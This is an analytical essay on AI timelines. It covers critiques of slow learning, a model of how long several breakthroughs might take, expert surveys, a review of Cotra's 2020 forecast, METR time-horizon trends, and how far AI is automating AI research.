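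Slow learning therefore matters most for rare and changing work. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a 2025 essay by Bouchard, adds work for which hardly any data exist. For privacy reasons, therapists seldom record their sessions. Important negotiations take place in private, and some factory machines appear in few videos or none.

Bouchard also uses AlphaStar to show what happens when a model can't adapt. Some top StarCraft players suspected that its win rate levelled off because the highest league has only 200 players in each region, so the same people met it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses while its parameters stayed fixed. This is an anecdote, but it shows how a system can reach a high standard and still lose ground to people who keep learning.

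Bouchard thinks nearly every occupation changes in this way. That is probably too strong. A company can retrain a model or describe a new rule in its input, so slow learning is only a problem where work changes faster than the company can make these updates. Testing may also slow progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that applications such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before they can improve. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

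Human-level AI probably needs efficient learning if "human-level" means doing every job as cheaply as a person, including the rare ones, but it may not if taking over most common office work is enough.

Kokotajlo pointed out that inefficiency could still matter, because a model that needs more data needs more computing power to train. Early transformative AI might therefore have to be data-efficient because nobody could yet afford to train a less efficient model. This is a good argument for a delay, but the length of the delay depends on how quickly computing power grows.

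### Can known methods supply what is missing?

Bouchard argues that companies can't make up for slow learning by scaling. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that repeating companies' scale-up of reinforcement learning for language models would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for only a modest gain.

The calculation assumes that the methods stay as inefficient as they are. According to figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, better algorithms have been making each unit of computing about three times as effective every year. At that rate, a million-fold improvement would take

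$$\frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln 3} \approx 12.6 \text{ years}$$

with no additional electricity. Those figures may not apply to reinforcement learning, and progress could slow down, but Bouchard is wrong to call the increase physically impossible.

Bouchard also asked why language models had not produced a single correct and original idea in any field, despite having been trained on almost everything written. The 2026 proofs are counterexamples from mathematics, though experts dispute how original some of them are.

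A harder question is whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which became central to every leading company's training during 2025, was itself a breakthrough.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* notes that the horizon rose only from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 9 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024, doubling about every 16 months. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. This suggests that the new method added something that larger pretraining runs did not.

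On the other hand, rewarding a system for outcomes that a program can check is an old idea that DeepMind's game-playing programs relied on, and only its application to a large pretrained model was new. Alexander's view that this was a kink in the trend rather than a paradigm shift is reasonable, but so is the view that combining two old methods can be a breakthrough.

Neither answer does much to support the view that human-level AI is far off. If the method was a breakthrough, it spread through the industry in about a year. If it wasn't, known methods could achieve more than the slow progress up to May 2024 suggested. A sceptic can still reply that the method didn't make training more data-efficient, since it takes so many attempts at each task.

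Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, sees the popularity of teaching models skills one by one as a sign that human-like learning isn't close. He is puzzled by people who are enthusiastic about this kind of training and also expect human-level AI soon. If a system that could learn Excel on the job were about to arrive, the money companies spend on teaching models such skills would be wasted. However, a company that expects something better in three years might still pay for the training so that it has something to sell in the meantime.

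### How long would several breakthroughs take?

Forecasters have no good data on the wait for a breakthrough, but an invented figure can show what follows from needing several. Suppose each one takes ten years on average and is equally likely to arrive in any year until it does. If three teams look for three breakthroughs at the same time, the first arrives after an average of 10/3 years. The wait for the next of the remaining two averages 10/2 years, and the last takes another ten:

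$$10\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac12+1\right) \approx 18.3 \text{ years}$$

If each breakthrough depends on the one before, the average is 30 years. The chance of having all k of them within t years is

$$\left(1-e^{-t/10}\right)^k \quad\text{at once, or}\quad 1-e^{-t/10}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{(t/10)^j}{j!} \quad\text{in sequence}$$

The table shows the results for seven years, and what happens if research becomes three times as fast.

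| Breakthroughs needed | Average wait (years) | Chance within 7 years | Average wait at triple speed | Chance within 7 years at triple speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 50% | 3.3 | 88% |
| Three, pursued at once | 18.3 | 13% | 6.1 | 68% |
| Five, pursued at once | 22.8 | 3% | 7.6 | 52% |
| Three, in sequence | 30 | 3% | 10 | 35% |
| Five, in sequence | 50 | 0.08% | 16.7 | 6% |

The chance ranges from one in two to less than one in a thousand, even though the ten-year average is the same in every case. It therefore depends heavily on the number of breakthroughs and their order, which critics who list missing abilities seldom discuss.

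The last row comes close to a forecast. In November 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000, and perhaps under 1 in 10,000. Getting even the 1 in 1,000 figure from ten-year breakthroughs requires assuming that about five are needed and that work on each can't start until the one before it is finished. Bouchard lists several unsolved problems but doesn't argue that researchers must solve them one after another.

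Bouchard also says that the missing knowledge might come soon or might take much longer than a hundred years, and wouldn't object to people saying they have no idea when AGI will arrive. This is hard to reconcile with a probability of 1 in 1,000 over seven years, which would mean an average wait of about 7,000 years if the chance were the same every year.

According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, Kokotajlo, who is known for forecasting that human-level AI will arrive soon, guessed that there is about an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman programmers within a year or two. At that rate, the average wait would be about twelve years, slightly longer than the ten in the table. So someone can expect human-level AI soon without expecting breakthroughs to come quickly, because they may think that one breakthrough is enough or that none is necessary.

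### Two conclusions from a missing idea

Byrnes and Bouchard both believe that current methods lack something fundamental. Bouchard therefore dismisses forecasts of AGI within a few years and expects the value of AI companies to collapse. Byrnes finds the same gap worrying, because he thinks the brain's way of learning is so much better that, with the right algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it from scratch.

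If he is right, existing computers are sufficient for human-level AI and only a new idea is missing. Someone who discovered it could then build human-level AI with little warning, and governments would have little influence over this by controlling large data centres. If enormous training runs are also needed, there would be more time after the discovery to see human-level AI coming.

Knoche originally wrote that Byrnes and Bouchard had drawn nearly opposite conclusions. Byrnes objected that their statements sounded compatible to him, although he strongly disagrees with Bouchard about many other things. He has a point, since if an idea is missing, human-level AI could take a long time to arrive and then arrive suddenly once someone finds it. A missing idea is by itself very weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody knows how hard the idea is to find.

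Knoche disagrees with both of them. Knoche thinks that most of the missing parts, such as world models and continual learning, are already known, but that researchers have yet to make them work together on open-ended tasks. Most of these parts reduce the need for data by using more computing power, so Knoche expects training an AGI to take at least a thousand times more computing power than the best gaming card provides.

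### What do experts expect?

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research in March 2025. It included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

Sceptics often cite this result, which supports the claim that known methods are not enough. But the question didn't include a date. A researcher who expected a new method in 2028 and AGI in 2030 could have given the same answer. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach, or as scaling one up.

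For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. A separate group estimated when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, and their forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

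An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Cotra had noticed the same weakness in an earlier survey in this series, and told Filan that slight changes in framing altered the answers a lot. The 2047 date suggests that researchers as a group don't rule out human-level AI in the next few decades, but it is not a good measure of when it will arrive.

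In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, when they expected AGI. It counted a system as AGI only if it could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who gave both of the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

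Most researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would be enough to reach human-level AI, while those in the AI Impacts survey gave even odds of reaching it by 2047. The surveys covered different groups, so one can't simply combine their answers. But if the two groups hold similar views, many researchers think something is missing and expect someone to find it within a few decades.

### Cotra's forecast six years later

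Cotra's 2020 forecast is a rare chance to check a detailed prediction. Her method can be written roughly as

$$P(\text{transformative AI by year } t) = (1-q)\,C(t)$$

where C(t) is the chance that someone can afford enough computing by year t, and q is the chance that no amount of computing she considered would be enough without a new idea. She started q at 10% and let it fall to 3% by 2100. In her interview with Filan, she said that breakthroughs might make transformative AI come sooner but that she didn't think they were needed. Someone who sets q at 90%, as many sceptics implicitly do, can never get more than a 10% chance this century from her method.

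*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines why Cotra's median forecast of about 2050 now looks late. She had assumed that effective computing, which takes account of better algorithms as well as more and cheaper chips, would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. A 2025 analysis by John Crox, using figures from Epoch AI, put the actual rate at 10.7. At that rate, effective computing grows by a factor of about 1.5 million in six years. At the rate Cotra assumed, it would grow by a factor of about 2,200 in the same time and take eleven years to reach 1.5 million.

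The largest error was about algorithms. Cotra expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200% a year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, a fairly easy task with less room for improvement, and she warned at the time that she had looked into this part of the forecast least. In her 2022 *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she changed her forecast to a 35% chance by 2036 and 50% by 2040. When Crox put the new growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the resulting date was 2030.

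Computing became available much faster than Cotra had expected, which weakens Kokotajlo's argument that early transformative AI would have to be data-efficient. But the corrected figures change only C(t). They don't show that q is small, so a sceptic who thinks a new idea is essential can accept them all and still reject the date of 2030. The main evidence on q is that models have kept improving for six years without what Alexander would call a paradigm shift.

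### Longer tasks

Time horizons measure progress more directly than computing does. METR, which introduced the measure, first used 170 tasks in software and research engineering that take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours. On a later version of its tests, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. It was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos soon afterwards. METR says its tasks are too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

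METR's original paper extrapolated the trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}$$

Counting from March 2026, models would reach that point in spring 2027 if the doubling time is four months, or in early 2028 if it is seven months, the average between 2019 and 2025.

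*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* accepts the trend but doubts that a month is long enough. It argues that coming up with an important new idea takes at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctorate, and takes METR's graph to suggest human-level AI in the 2030s. A four-year doctorate at 2,000 hours a year is 8,000 hours, or about nine doublings from 16 hours. AI would reach that length in early 2029 at the faster rate and in mid-2031 at the slower one. These dates assume that the trend continues far beyond anything METR has measured.

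METR's tasks are also easier to check than most work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon on software tasks that are especially easy to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and could plausibly be well over 100 times as long. Its author had expected a factor of about four. If ease of checking makes that much difference among software tasks, the horizon in management or medicine could be far shorter than METR's figures. A long horizon also doesn't show that a model could keep learning for a year in one organisation, because each task is separate from the others.

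### Can AI find the missing ideas?

According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If the plan worked, slow learning would not delay human-level AI for long. Bouchard thinks it can't work, because research changes constantly and can't be done by a system that needs a lot of data to adapt.

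By late 2026 AI was doing part of the work of AI research. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities, and OpenAI's agents needed human help on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both companies were assessing their own progress, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

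An outside test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a success rate, but they suggest that the agents were better at running experiments than at interpreting the results.

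Automating a share of research speeds up the whole by less than one might expect. If AI does a fraction p of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual pace, research becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

times as fast. With p at 26%, that is a factor of 1.35, which would shorten three ten-year breakthroughs in sequence from 30 years to about 22. To make research three times as fast, AI would have to take over two-thirds of the work. Anthropic's figure rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, so this could happen soon if the rise continues, but the easiest work to hand over has probably gone first.

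Redwood Research expected AI progress in 2026 to be faster than in 2025, partly because AI had become more useful for this kind of work. However, researchers spend time waiting for training runs. A company whose computers already run day and night can't test three times as many ideas by tripling its researchers, unless they also make each experiment smaller.
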